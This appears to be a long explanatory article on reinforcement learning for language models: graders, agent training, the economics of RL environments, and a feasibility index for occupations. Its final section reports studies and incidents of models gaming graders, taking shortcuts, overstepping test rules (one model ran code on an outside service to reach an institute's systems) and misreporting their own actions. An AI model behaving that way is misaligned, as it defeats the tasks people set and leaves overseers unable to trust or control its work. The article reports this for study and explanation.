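Rubric graders extend RL to tasks without a single right answer. Barber and Denain describe a common arrangement in which a language model judges an attempt against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A letter refusing an expense claim, for example, might have to give the reason, cite the right rule, explain how to appeal and avoid accusing the employee of fraud. A letter that meets three of the four criteria could earn 0.75. Partial scores also help when no attempt is perfect, because the training program can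 still favour a letter that scored 0.75 over others that scored 0.25 and 0.5.

However, the judge is again a model, and a policy can learn which outputs the judge scores highly. In the last round of R1's training, Guo and colleagues used rewards from learned preference models only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### Tools, screens and long attempts

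R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. Adding them barely changes the learning rule. The model writes a request, such as a search query or a command, then a program carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model continues until it gives an answer or finishes changing a file, and the grader then scores the outcome.

*ParaAgent* (2026) gives a small example of such training. Its researchers first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 10,906 example attempts at using tools, so that it had some practice before RL began. During RL, the model had at most 15 turns per attempt and could make up to three tool calls per turn. An attempt that ran out of turns without an answer earned a reward of −0.5.

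Computer use works the same way, except that the model observes a screen and operates applications through it. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes RL over entire attempts to improve abilities that single responses do not test, such as recovering from an error or staying consistent across several applications. These attempts are slow, vary greatly in length, and can contain so many turns that training on a full attempt as a single sequence would take far too long.

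*GLM-5* (2026) describes training in more than 10,000 environments built from real software-engineering work, as well as on terminal and search tasks. Expensive chips would stand idle if training waited for the slowest attempt in every batch, so training runs asynchronously, with some machines producing attempts while others update the model from those already complete. An attempt may therefore begin under one version of the policy and end under another, so its reward partly reflects choices the current model would no longer make. GLM-5's developers limit how much tokens from older versions can influence an update.

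DeepSeek's engineers cap the share of outdated material and ignore tokens that are too old, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. They also found that short attempts finish first and dominate the early batches, so their system can discard some of them to keep the model from adapting too closely to short work.

DeepSeek defines each training task as a problem, an environment and a way of checking the result, and uses models to build many of its tasks. It rewards a model for building tasks that are hard and have no serious flaws. Some of the environments imitate business software, and others come from public code repositories. Companies also buy such tasks from specialist suppliers.

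The model's scores on coding tests kept rising as RL continued, and letting it work with up to a million tokens raised them further on the longest tasks. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, it solved 74.2% of the tasks, compared with 54.4% for its predecessor. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, which contains extremely long tasks, the score rose from 7.6% to 30.0%. DeepSeek had also built a larger base model on better data, so neither improvement can be credited to RL alone.

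Long attempts are expensive, and DeepSeek made the expense part of the written goal. The prompt contains an effort number b from 1 to 100, and the program subtracts a penalty that grows with the length of the model's reasoning up to a cap. The rate of this penalty is

k(b) = k₀ · exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

where k₀ is the rate at the lowest effort used in training, b_min, and τ controls how quickly it falls. Training compares attempts only with others at the same effort, so a short answer to a low-effort request never competes with a long answer to a high-effort one. Raising the number from 25 to 100 increased the DeepSWE score from 66.0% to 74.2%, and took roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens. Like the maze networks of Schaul and colleagues, which took the desired square as an input, a single policy learns to behave differently according to the goal it receives.

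### Teams of agents

A long task also fills the model's context, the text it can take into account at once, with searches and intermediate results. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes a system in which a main agent hands parts of a research question to subagents, copies of the same model that start with only a short brief in their context. Each subagent runs its own searches and returns only a report, which keeps the main agent's context short.

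Dividing the work can also save time. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that a group of agents finished searches for many separate items up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The score for finding the right items and leaving out wrong ones rose from 72.8% with a single agent to 79.0% with the group.

Training a team raises the problem of credit again, now across agents as well as steps. If a team succeeds even though one subagent returned a useless report, a shared reward would reinforce that subagent's work too. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains the main agent and the subagents together and divides the team's advantage according to how much each report contributed. The reward depends only on the outcome. The paper measures speed separately, by comparing the total work with the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. If planning takes 5 minutes,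 three subagents work in parallel for 10 minutes each, and combining their reports takes 5 minutes, the total work is 40 minutes but the critical path is 20, so the team is twice as fast as one agent doing everything in turn.

DeepSeek includes speed in the reward. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a team mode in which a lead agent creates teammates that share one copy of the code and can message one another. The reward combines success at the task, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty based on the critical path. The bonus encourages teamwork even when a task doesn't need it, and the penalty discourages teammates from waiting for one another.

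In DeepSeek's preliminary tests, teams of agents scored higher than single agents at every deadline. With 8 hours on ProgramBench, a test of building software, 30.0% of the teams' attempts reached the near-complete standard, compared with 20.4% for single agents. With 20 hours on another software test, FrontierSWE v2, teams averaged 32.9% and single agents 28.2%. The researchers compared the best team arrangements they observed with the strongest single-agent results available. Both had the same time limits, but several agents working at once can use much more computing in the same hours.

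## Which kinds of work can be turned into training tasks, and at what cost?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on mathematics and programming problems that came with known answers or tests. Expense claims, contracts and slide decks rarely have these, so somebody has to build an environment and a grader before a developer can train a model on such work. AI developers now buy much of this from specialist companies, and the prices they pay give some idea of how far training can extend beyond mathematics and code.

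### What a training task consists of

A training task has a prompt that states the goal, an environment to act in, and a grader. Barber and Denain give bug fixing as an example from programming. The builder uses a software project's recorded history to restore the code to just before its engineers fixed a particular bug. The environment is that old version of the code, with an operating system and the usual tools, and the prompt describes the problem. The grader runs the project's tests, checking that those that failed because of the bug now pass and that those that already passed still do. The builder knows that a solution exists because the engineers found one. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a newsletter article on the trade in training data, vendors spend huge sums buying companies' private code for this purpose.

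ChinaTalk's example from office work is making a slide deck. A developer that wants its model to make better presentations asks a vendor for a working copy of PowerPoint, where the model can practise as often as needed. No test can establish that a deck is good, so the vendor pays management consultants, designers and other experts to write a rubric or grade sample decks. The vendor therefore has to create both the software and the grading standard, whereas the coding task uses a check that the engineers had already written for their own purposes.

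Some environments now imitate entire workplaces. *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, a summary by the radio station WOWO of a report in The Atlantic, describes Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer simulated by the company Turing. Its imaginary employees have salaries, performance reviews, disputes and office gossip. Another simulation contains a wrongful-death lawsuit against an assisted-living home, with more than 100 invented documents. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data company Mercor, divides an environment into worlds, apps and tasks. In those terms, Cirrus Sleep is a world, its e-mail program is an app, and a builder can set many tasks in that world.

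Inventing the workplace also makes scoring easier. If the builder wrote the e-mail that changed a price, the grader can check whether the model used the new price. With a real company's archive, somebody would first have to find out which price was right.

### How checkable is the work?

Wei's rule, that training gets easier as checking gets easier, treats verifiability as a matter of degree. The early evidence fits. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* notes that o1 improved most over GPT-4o in subjects with clear right answers and that reasoning models struggled to improve elsewhere. But a type of work can be easy to check in one respect and hard in another. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions to a programming task may pass the tests, although some are better engineering than others. The tests give them all the same reward.

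A program can exactly check a good deal of office work. Barber and Denain's examples include finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of Airbnb, calculating five-year growth rates for a list of companies on a copy of a Bloomberg financial terminal, and making a spreadsheet table of revenue by region. A memo advising a client whether to buy one of those companies is harder to check. The result may take years to appear and will depend on much besides the advice, and two experts who read the memo today may disagree about it.

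A builder can often make vague work easier to check by choosing the right piece of it. In August 2026 Halluminate, a nine-person company that builds environments for finance, published a test of 88 tasks modelled on real company acquisitions, according to Inc. Russia. Specialists in such deals wrote and checked the tasks. In one, an agent must draft changes to a services contract from 160 files, 21 e-mails and the minutes of four meetings. The terms of the deal change along the way, so the agent must find the latest instructions. It must also leave alone every clause that nobody asked to change. Those two requirements are much easier to score than whether the contract is good. The tasks were still difficult, and the best of seven leading models averaged 51%.

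When no reliable grader exists, developers can still train a model to imitate good examples. Imitation needs only one good attempt at a task, but a person or a machine must already be able to do the work, as with the clerks' old claims. Barber and Denain heard that training by imitation had been growing, especially for work that combines reasoning with tool use.

### What tasks cost to build

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies, younger AI companies and leading labs. Several agreed a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. One founder said $20,000 was possible but rare, and the figure comes up for especially complex software engineering. Contracts often ran to six or seven figures a quarter.

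Building the environment adds to the cost. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* explains that the labs outsource this work because copying websites is slow, routine programming. One copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 copy used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each. A coding environment often holds a single task, but it is cheap to set up.

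Experts' pay accounts for much of the price of a task. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors, $60 to $150 for lawyers and $60 to $180 for finance experts. The average on its platform is $111 an hour. At that rate, $200 buys less than two hours of an expert's time and $2,000 about eighteen.

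A difficult coding task takes longer. Mechanize, which builds such tasks, tells applicants that a typical one takes about a week from idea to submission. Its job advertisement, *AI Trainer / RL Task Designer*, offers a salary of $300,000 a year. At that rate, each task costs nearly $6,000 in pay, about three times the top of the usual range that Barber and Denain reported. Such a task has to sell at an unusually high price or to several buyers.

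Vendors commonly sell the same product to several buyers. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones, so a vendor with six likely customers earns more by selling to all of them. An extra copy costs the vendor almost nothing. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that the data company Micro1 makes a gross margin of 80 to 90% on ready-made data that it can sell more than once.

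Vendors have reason to sell quickly, because models learn little from tasks they can already solve. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who writes problems for the data company Surge AI, told an interviewer that he writes ones he is sure no model will solve for two years. According to Dagens PS, he then gives them to the latest ChatGPT and sees the answer half an hour later. Halluminate's chief executive estimates that environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for the leading models. Tasks would then become about three to four times as complex each year, while experts' hours are not getting cheaper.

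### The move into office work

By January 2026, one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and a founder said skills from mathematics tasks carried over less well to other work. Interviewees expected growth in tasks based on office workflows, such as filing an expense report, updating customer records or making slides from a brief. One founder said labs look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable, and called these workflows "perfect for that".

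Investors have since funded the same idea. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, that the San Francisco company Plato had raised $16M to build simulated jobs for AI agents, with backers including Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Scale AI, one of the oldest data companies, said in February that nearly half of its new training-data projects involved RL environments.

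Existing software companies have an advantage here because they know their own products better than any imitator. Barber and Denain point to partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and between OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, although the terms are not public. Other companies resist, including Amazon, which sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and has blocked most AI agents from its site. A vendor can imitate Amazon's pages, but the imitation will lack anything the vendor can't see from outside.

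### Quality control

Several people told Barber and Denain that the hardest part of the business is making more tasks without lowering their quality. One founder said it was harder to manage experts and check their work than to find them. Contractors may, for example, have a language model write the task without saying so. Foody has since said that the labs' demand for experts is three to four times what Mercor can supply. Mercor makes its money by supplying experts, so that estimate calls for some caution, but checking more work does require more experts.

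Most of the effort goes into getting the grader right. Mechanize writes that the idea and a preliminary grader are usually the easy part, and that quality assurance takes the most time. A grader must reject attempts that earn the reward by a trick and accept correct solutions that its author did not foresee. If no attempt ever passes, the task may be very hard or impossible, and the builder can find out only by having another person solve it without seeing the answer. One lab researcher said that most people produce buggy copies of websites with AI coding tools, and that many of the resulting environments are useless.

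When an unfair grader rejects a correct solution, training can make that solution less probable, which does more harm than wasting the attempt. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a bug, and two fix it in different ways, but the tests accept only one. GRPO gives the accepted fix an advantage of +2.65 and the other correct fix −0.38, the same as the six failures.

Even well-known tasks have this problem. 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the software test on which R1 scored 49.2%, after a check of 138 of its tasks found substantial faults in 59.4%. Chinese developers have also become more careful about buying data. Some now train models with and without a purchased data set to measure what it contributes, and they blacklist suppliers whose data is poor.

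### What tasks cost to use

A developer also pays for the computing that each task consumes, and this may exceed the purchase price. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, put the computing at $2,400 per task. Their company is Mechanize, which, according to Mechanize's *Software Engineering Intern* (2026), another of its advertisements, sells to the leading AI labs. It therefore benefits if buyers accept the argument that cheap tasks are a false economy. The calculation is short:

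500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $7.50 per attempt

$7.50 × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 training runs = $2,400 per task

Each input to the $2,400 estimate is open to question. Erdil and colleagues wrote that advanced tasks took about 100,000 tokens at the time, and they reached 500,000 by assuming a fivefold increase within a year. With 100,000 tokens, the total is $480. The $15 was the price that xAI charged customers for the output of its model Grok 4, so it measures what a developer could have earned by selling the computing, which is more than the computing costs to provide. Erdil and colleagues took the 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but the training of R1-Zero used 16 per question, which would reduce the total to $600. If an attempt costs $1 instead of $7.50, the 320 attempts cost $320. But tasks that involve teams of agents could cost more than the estimate.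 The $2,400 is best read as a plausible figure for long software tasks that could be several times too high or too low. Barber and Denain repeat Mechanize's figure and did not estimate it separately.

Erdil and colleagues argue that a developer who spends $2,400 on computing to train on a task should not use a task that cost only $100. Whether that is right depends on how much more the model learns from a better task. With $2,400 of computing for each, a $100 task costs $2,500 in total and a $2,000 task costs $4,400, so the cheaper task is better value only if the model learns more than 57% as much from it. With $320 of computing for each, the totals are $420 and $2,320, and the threshold falls to 18%. Expensive tasks therefore make sense when attempts are long and expensive, as in advanced software engineering, and much less sense for short office tasks.

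They also predicted that labs would be paying a few thousand dollars per task by about August 2026. Five months after the prediction, Barber and Denain's usual range still stopped at $2,000. The Chinese prices that 虎嗅 reported in November 2026 are lower, but they are for recordings of work, without the environment and the grader. A recording of how a user did something sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440), and a complete recording of a piece of office work can sell for about 10,000 yuan (nearly $1,500).

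Suppose a developer trains a model to handle expense claims, paying $300,000 for a faithful copy of the claims software and $1,000 each for 300 tasks. If Mechanize's figure of $2,400 of computing per task is right, computing adds $720,000, for a total of $1.32 million. In the earlier example, a system that was right nine times in ten and took thirty seconds to check saved 4.9 minutes per claim. If a clerk's time costs $30 an hour, that saves $2.45 per claim before the system's running costs, so the developer's spending would be recovered after about 540,000 claims. A company with 50,000 claims could not justify the expense, but a developer selling the same model to thousands of companies easily could, provided the training also works on claims software that differs from the copy.

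### How much developers spend

Total spending is harder to establish than prices. Barber and Denain cite a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in the year from September 2025. Wing VC, an investment firm, estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was actually spending tens of millions of dollars a year and would likely spend three to five times as much into 2026. Even five times $90 million would be $450 million, less than half of what Anthropic had reportedly discussed. All these amounts are small compared with the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain say OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

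The vendors' revenues have grown quickly since then. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relayed The Information's report that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of it came from companies that develop foundation models, and Mercor paid roughly two thirds of it to its experts. Investors valued the company at $20 billion in November, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Halluminate says that its annualized revenue has passed $50 million and that four of the five large American labs with closed models are paying customers.

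These figures cannot be added up to estimate the market for training tasks, because most vendors also sell older services such as grading a model's answers. The same problem affects the estimate, reported by ChinaTalk, that American companies are selling half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that this estimate, which comes from Forbes, covers a broader category than RL environments, for which no separate figure exists.

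### Scoring every occupation

Prices exist only for work that somebody has already tried to turn into training tasks. To assess the rest, Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London and Philip Moreira Tomei of the AI Objectives Institute built the RL Feasibility Index, which King's College London's *Artificial intelligence is changing...and so are assumptions about its impact on jobs* (2026) announced in May. The index covers 17,951 tasks from O*NET, a database of American occupations. A language model read each task's description and job title and judged how feasible an environment would be, without anyone building one. The revised version uses Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

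The model first classifies each task by whether it requires substantial physical work. If it does, the task scores zero and the model does not score it on anything else. This physical gate excluded 40.7% of tasks in the May version and 43.9% in the revised one. The model scores every remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, where 10 is the most favourable to RL. The averages below are for tasks that passed the gate in the revised version.

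| Dimension | What earns a 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result with certainty | 5.2 |
| Simulability | The setting is digital and trivially cheap to copy | 5.6 |
| Observability | All relevant information is available in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | Every case has the same structure | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | One input leads to one output in a single step | 5.4 |
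| Feedback | Specific feedback arrives at every step | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Software can do the work without clicking through screens | 6.6 |
| Tangible output | The work leaves a product that can be judged by itself | 6.6 |

The index for a task is

100 × (average of the eight scores − 1) / 9

so a task with 10 on everything gets 100 and a task with 1 on everything gets 0. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with more weight on the tasks that O*NET rates as more important.

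The average occupation has a feasibility score of 29. Among broad occupational groups, computing and mathematics has the highest average, followed by office and administrative support, and construction has the lowest. King's College London identifies data-entry and payroll clerks as the most exposed and says the physical demands of the work protect stonemasons and floor layers. Feasibility is highest in the eighth of ten wage groups, and executives score lowest of any seniority level.

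Klein Teeselink and Moreira Tomei compared these scores with the most widely cited earlier index, which asks whether a language model could halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two indices move together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. Across occupations, the correlation was 0.88 in the May version and 0.91 in the revised one. When they left out physical tasks, it fell to 0.15 and 0.38 respectively. Most of the agreement therefore comes from physical tasks such as bricklaying, which both indices rate low. Among digital tasks, the indices measure different things, and the change between versions suggests that the relationship between them is not very stable.

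The two indexes disagree most about jobs that involve monitoring and controlling things. Power plant operators, air traffic controllers and railroad conductors rank low on the earlier index because little of their work consists of text. They rank high on the new one because they choose among a limited set of actions and instruments report the results at once. Musicians and chief executives rank high on the earlier index because a language model can save them time, but low on the new one because it is hard to simulate their surroundings or agree on what counts as success. None of the eight dimensions measures the harm that a mistake can do, although the instructions tell the model to consider the stakes. A high score for a nuclear reactor operator therefore means that somebody could build a good training simulator, not that the trained system should be allowed to run the reactor.

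### How far to trust the index

A weakness of the formula is that high scores on other dimensions can make up for a very low score on verification. A task that scores 2 on verification and 8 on the other seven dimensions averages 58 / 8 = 7.25, which gives an index of 100 × (7.25 − 1) / 9, or 69. Data-entry keyers scored 71 in the May version, so the index rates work whose result can hardly be checked almost the same as typing records into a database, which is easy to check. If the index depended only on a task's lowest-scoring dimension, the first task would score 100 × (2 − 1) / 9, or 11.

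Klein Teeselink and Moreira Tomei weight the dimensions equally because, they write, each captures a distinct aspect of feasibility and none dominates once a task has passed the physical gate. They argue that a perfectly checkable task that nobody can simulate is no better suited to RL than one that is easy to simulate but impossible to check. Equal weights also let them avoid using arbitrary expert opinion to rank dimensions whose importance may differ between types of task. The comparison of the two tasks is sound, but it supports a different formula. An average lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another, which it should not do if either defect is enough to prevent training. In their rubric, they call simulability a prerequisite.

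The flaw affects fewer tasks than one might expect because the eight scores tend to rise and fall together. A single underlying factor accounts for 69% of their variation, with verification and feedback contributing most to it, so tasks with one very low score and seven high ones must be rare. A different formula would probably leave the ranking of broad groups much the same, but it might change the rank of a particular job. Mental health counsellors, for example, score five to seven points above the median occupation, although the rubric uses the results of psychotherapy as its example of something that professionals dispute. This is partly because the median is low. So many occupations consist largely of physical tasks scored at zero that a middling score on digital tasks is enough to rank above half of all occupations.

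The scores also depend on the language model's judgement of the work. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, ranked occupations almost identically, with correlations of about 0.97. The instructions therefore produce consistent answers, but models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. On the digital tasks, the correlation with human ratings from the earlier index was slightly negative, at −0.10. The human raters were answering a different question, so this does not prove the models wrong, but no human judgement yet supports the scores on these tasks, where they matter most. Each score is also partly a forecast, because the instructions tell the model to consider what will be feasible within five years, including expected progress in using AI models as judges.

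In their abstract, Klein Teeselink and Moreira Tomei say that they validated the rubric "against confirmed deployment cases". In their conclusion, they say that the index still has to be tested against the actual adoption of automation and that the language models may be biased. Both statements about testing can be true, because known deployments can confirm that some high-scoring work has been automated but cannot show how much other high-scoring work has not, or how often low-scoring work has.

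The May version did include one test against the labour market. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher, the typical distance of a score from the average, had 2.9% fewer job postings, with a p-value of 0.085. If the index had no connection with postings, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in twelve, more often than the one in twenty that economists usually accept. King's College London described the result as a sign that the labour market "may already be shifting". The result cannot support a much stronger claim, because employers could also be advertising fewer clerical jobs because ordinary chatbots make clerks faster, or because they hired too many people a few years earlier. The index cannot be used to separate either explanation from the effect of RL. Klein Teeselink and Moreira Tomei stress that the scores measure exposure to automation.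 Whether anyone automates the work depends on wages, legal limits and, as with the expense claims, whether people do the same task often enough to repay the cost of building an environment for it.

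## What goes wrong when the stated goal differs from the intended one?

Even with a good copy of the workplace and a working grader, a system may learn something other than the intended job. For example, the e-mail penalty favoured an expense-claims system that never asks questions, a problem that a better-chosen penalty would have avoided. Theorists have asked how far careful design can prevent such problems, and whether there are goals that no reward can express.

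### Goals that a reward cannot express

Most RL theory assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any such reward. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies are acceptable (always up, down, left or right), but no Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy.

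A smaller case, with the either-or structure of another of their examples, shows why. Suppose two expense claims arrive one after the other, and the company wants the system to send exactly one to an auditor, no matter which. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for auditing the first and second claims, and n₁ and n₂ the rewards for not auditing them. The acceptable policies earn a₁ + n₂ and n₁ + a₂. The unacceptable ones, which audit both claims or neither, earn a₁ + a₂ and n₁ + n₂. Both pairs add up to a₁ + a₂ + n₁ + n₂, so the two acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the two unacceptable ones.

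Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It needs a complete description of a finite environment, which no office can supply. When they ran it on random tasks in tiny environments, mostly with four situations and three actions, nearly every setting included some tasks that no reward could express.

Recording earlier events in the situation can remove the obstacle. If the situation includes whether the first claim went to audit, the reward for auditing the second can depend on it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that a simple procedure for enlarging the situation resolved one of the original counterexamples. A language model's situation already contains the whole text so far, and graders usually score the finished attempt, so "exactly one audit" is easy to reward.

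Other goals still cannot be expressed as a reward because they concern a policy's behaviour over many attempts. Suppose the company wants a random tenth of claims audited, so that nobody can predict which. If auditing a claim earns *a* and not auditing it earns *n*, a policy that audits with probability *p* earns an average of *p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *n*. This average is highest at *p* = 0 or *p* = 1, unless *a* and *n* are equal, in which case it is the same for every *p*. No choice of *a* and *n* therefore makes auditing one in ten the single best policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines other kinds of difficult task, including those with several objectives and those in which the designer cares about risk as well as the average.

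### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Usually a suitable reward exists but nobody can write it down exactly, so the designer uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a higher proxy score can never mean a worse result. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

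J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) but J_true(A) < J_true(B)

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the stated goal counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms. If the stated goal counts the attic and the bedroom, it never scores a worse result for the owner above a better one, provided that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

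Trained policies choose actions with some probability, however, and this brings the reversal back. Suppose policy A cleans only the attic, every day, while policy B cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days in ten. On the proxy that counts the attic and bedroom, A scores 1 and B scores 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all probabilistic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally.

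This test is strict because a proxy fails it if a reversal exists anywhere, even one that training would never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition, under which training counts as reward hacking only if the trained policy has a lower true reward than a reference policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. Skalse and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a proxy is useful at first, because the true reward rises with it, but the true reward then collapses while the proxy keeps climbing.

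### The right reward and the wrong aim

In reward hacking, the system exploits a fault in the score. In goal misgeneralisation, the score is right throughout training, but the system learns a different aim that happens to earn the same score.

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still ran competently to the end of the level and missed it. Getting the coin and running to the right had earned identical rewards, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal.

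More varied levels helped, but a better grader would not have, since the grader had made no mistakes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the system to find coins placed anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), a different method learned the intended goal by continuing to train on the new levels without rewards.

Many such coincidences occur in office work. If every training claim with a blurred receipt happened to be fraudulent, a system could learn to refuse any claim with a blurred receipt and score perfectly. Reading its training attempts would not reveal the error, so someone would have to think to test it on an honest claim with a blurred receipt.

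### When language models take shortcuts

Language models understand ordinary instructions, so they often notice when a high score doesn't reflect what the user wanted, but they can still pursue it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, describes models that exploited faults in scoring code even though, when asked, they disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew what the user wanted.

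Difficulty is one of the best-studied causes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, analysing logs and speeding up a program. Each job had an honest solution and some unintended shortcuts. The hard version of a job had the same shortcuts but needed more honest work, typically 23 tool calls instead of 12. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of several models took a shortcut.

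| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The rate of shortcuts rose for all 13 models. The increases for models near zero are too small to be reliable individually, so the evidence is that all 13 rates rose. Shortcuts also became much more frequent in chains of five linked steps, where the models first had to produce work to meet criteria they could not check themselves.

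DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share a base model, so the gap between 0.6% and 13.9% suggests that RL encourages shortcuts. Thaman treats the gap as strong evidence that RL is associated with shortcuts, but not as proof that it causes them, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways. For example, R1-Zero was not trained to follow ordinary instructions, which may explain part of its behaviour.

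Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, also found that shortcuts became more frequent as word and number puzzles got harder, for most models and games. They planted shortcuts in the puzzles so that a program could detect with certainty when a model took one, then tested five models at five levels of difficulty, with ten attempts for each combination. When three of the models played ten games in a row with a memory of earlier ones, a model that had taken the shortcut once almost always took it again. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which covers eight models and twenty programming tasks, reports that more models tended to attempt shortcuts on tasks at the edge of their ability.

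An experiment in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, suggests how training produces this pattern. Researchers trained a model of about a billion parameters to write short texts that met a list of requirements. Without telling the model, they added a bonus for using the word "silver". Half the model's answers contained the word after 77 training steps when the requirements were moderately hard, 47 when they were so easy that the model always met them, and 38 when they were nearly impossible.

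The difference arises because training compares attempts within groups. If all the attempts at a question meet the requirements equally well, or all fail, only the bonus distinguishes them, so training reinforces "silver". On moderately hard tasks, the attempts keep differing in ways that reflect the intended skill.

Harder tasks do not always bring more hacking. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), small models hacked less on a harder set of programming problems, probably because cheating had also become harder, whereas Thaman had kept the shortcuts equally easy in both versions. Models also differ in how readily they learn to cheat. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 programming problems with deliberately faulty graders. The Qwen 3 models learned to exploit these graders very slowly, if at all, under RL. After training on examples of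 exploits, Qwen 3 32B used new ones without prompting in under 5% of cases, compared with about 25% for GPT-OSS 20B.

Long projects carry a different risk, because a large program can pass its visible checks and still be broken. In *SpecBench* (2026), the worst gap between the visible score and real quality was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. More capable models had smaller gaps.

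### How often current models cheat

The security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often AI models cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places.

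The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. All the leading developers now use RL, so RL alone does not lead to frequent cheating. However, these rates come from 25 test scenarios, and a model that cheats 0.8% of the time in those tests may cheat more or less often when it settles expense claims.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers security tests in which a model must break into a simulated system while obeying rules about what it may touch. Every model the institute analysed broke the rules at least some of the time, and more capable models did not consistently do so more or less often. In one test that was accidentally impossible to solve, the model kept trying workarounds until it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert.

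In September 2026 OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of alignment failures. According to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help but worse on alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people want. It did not always tell users the truth about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

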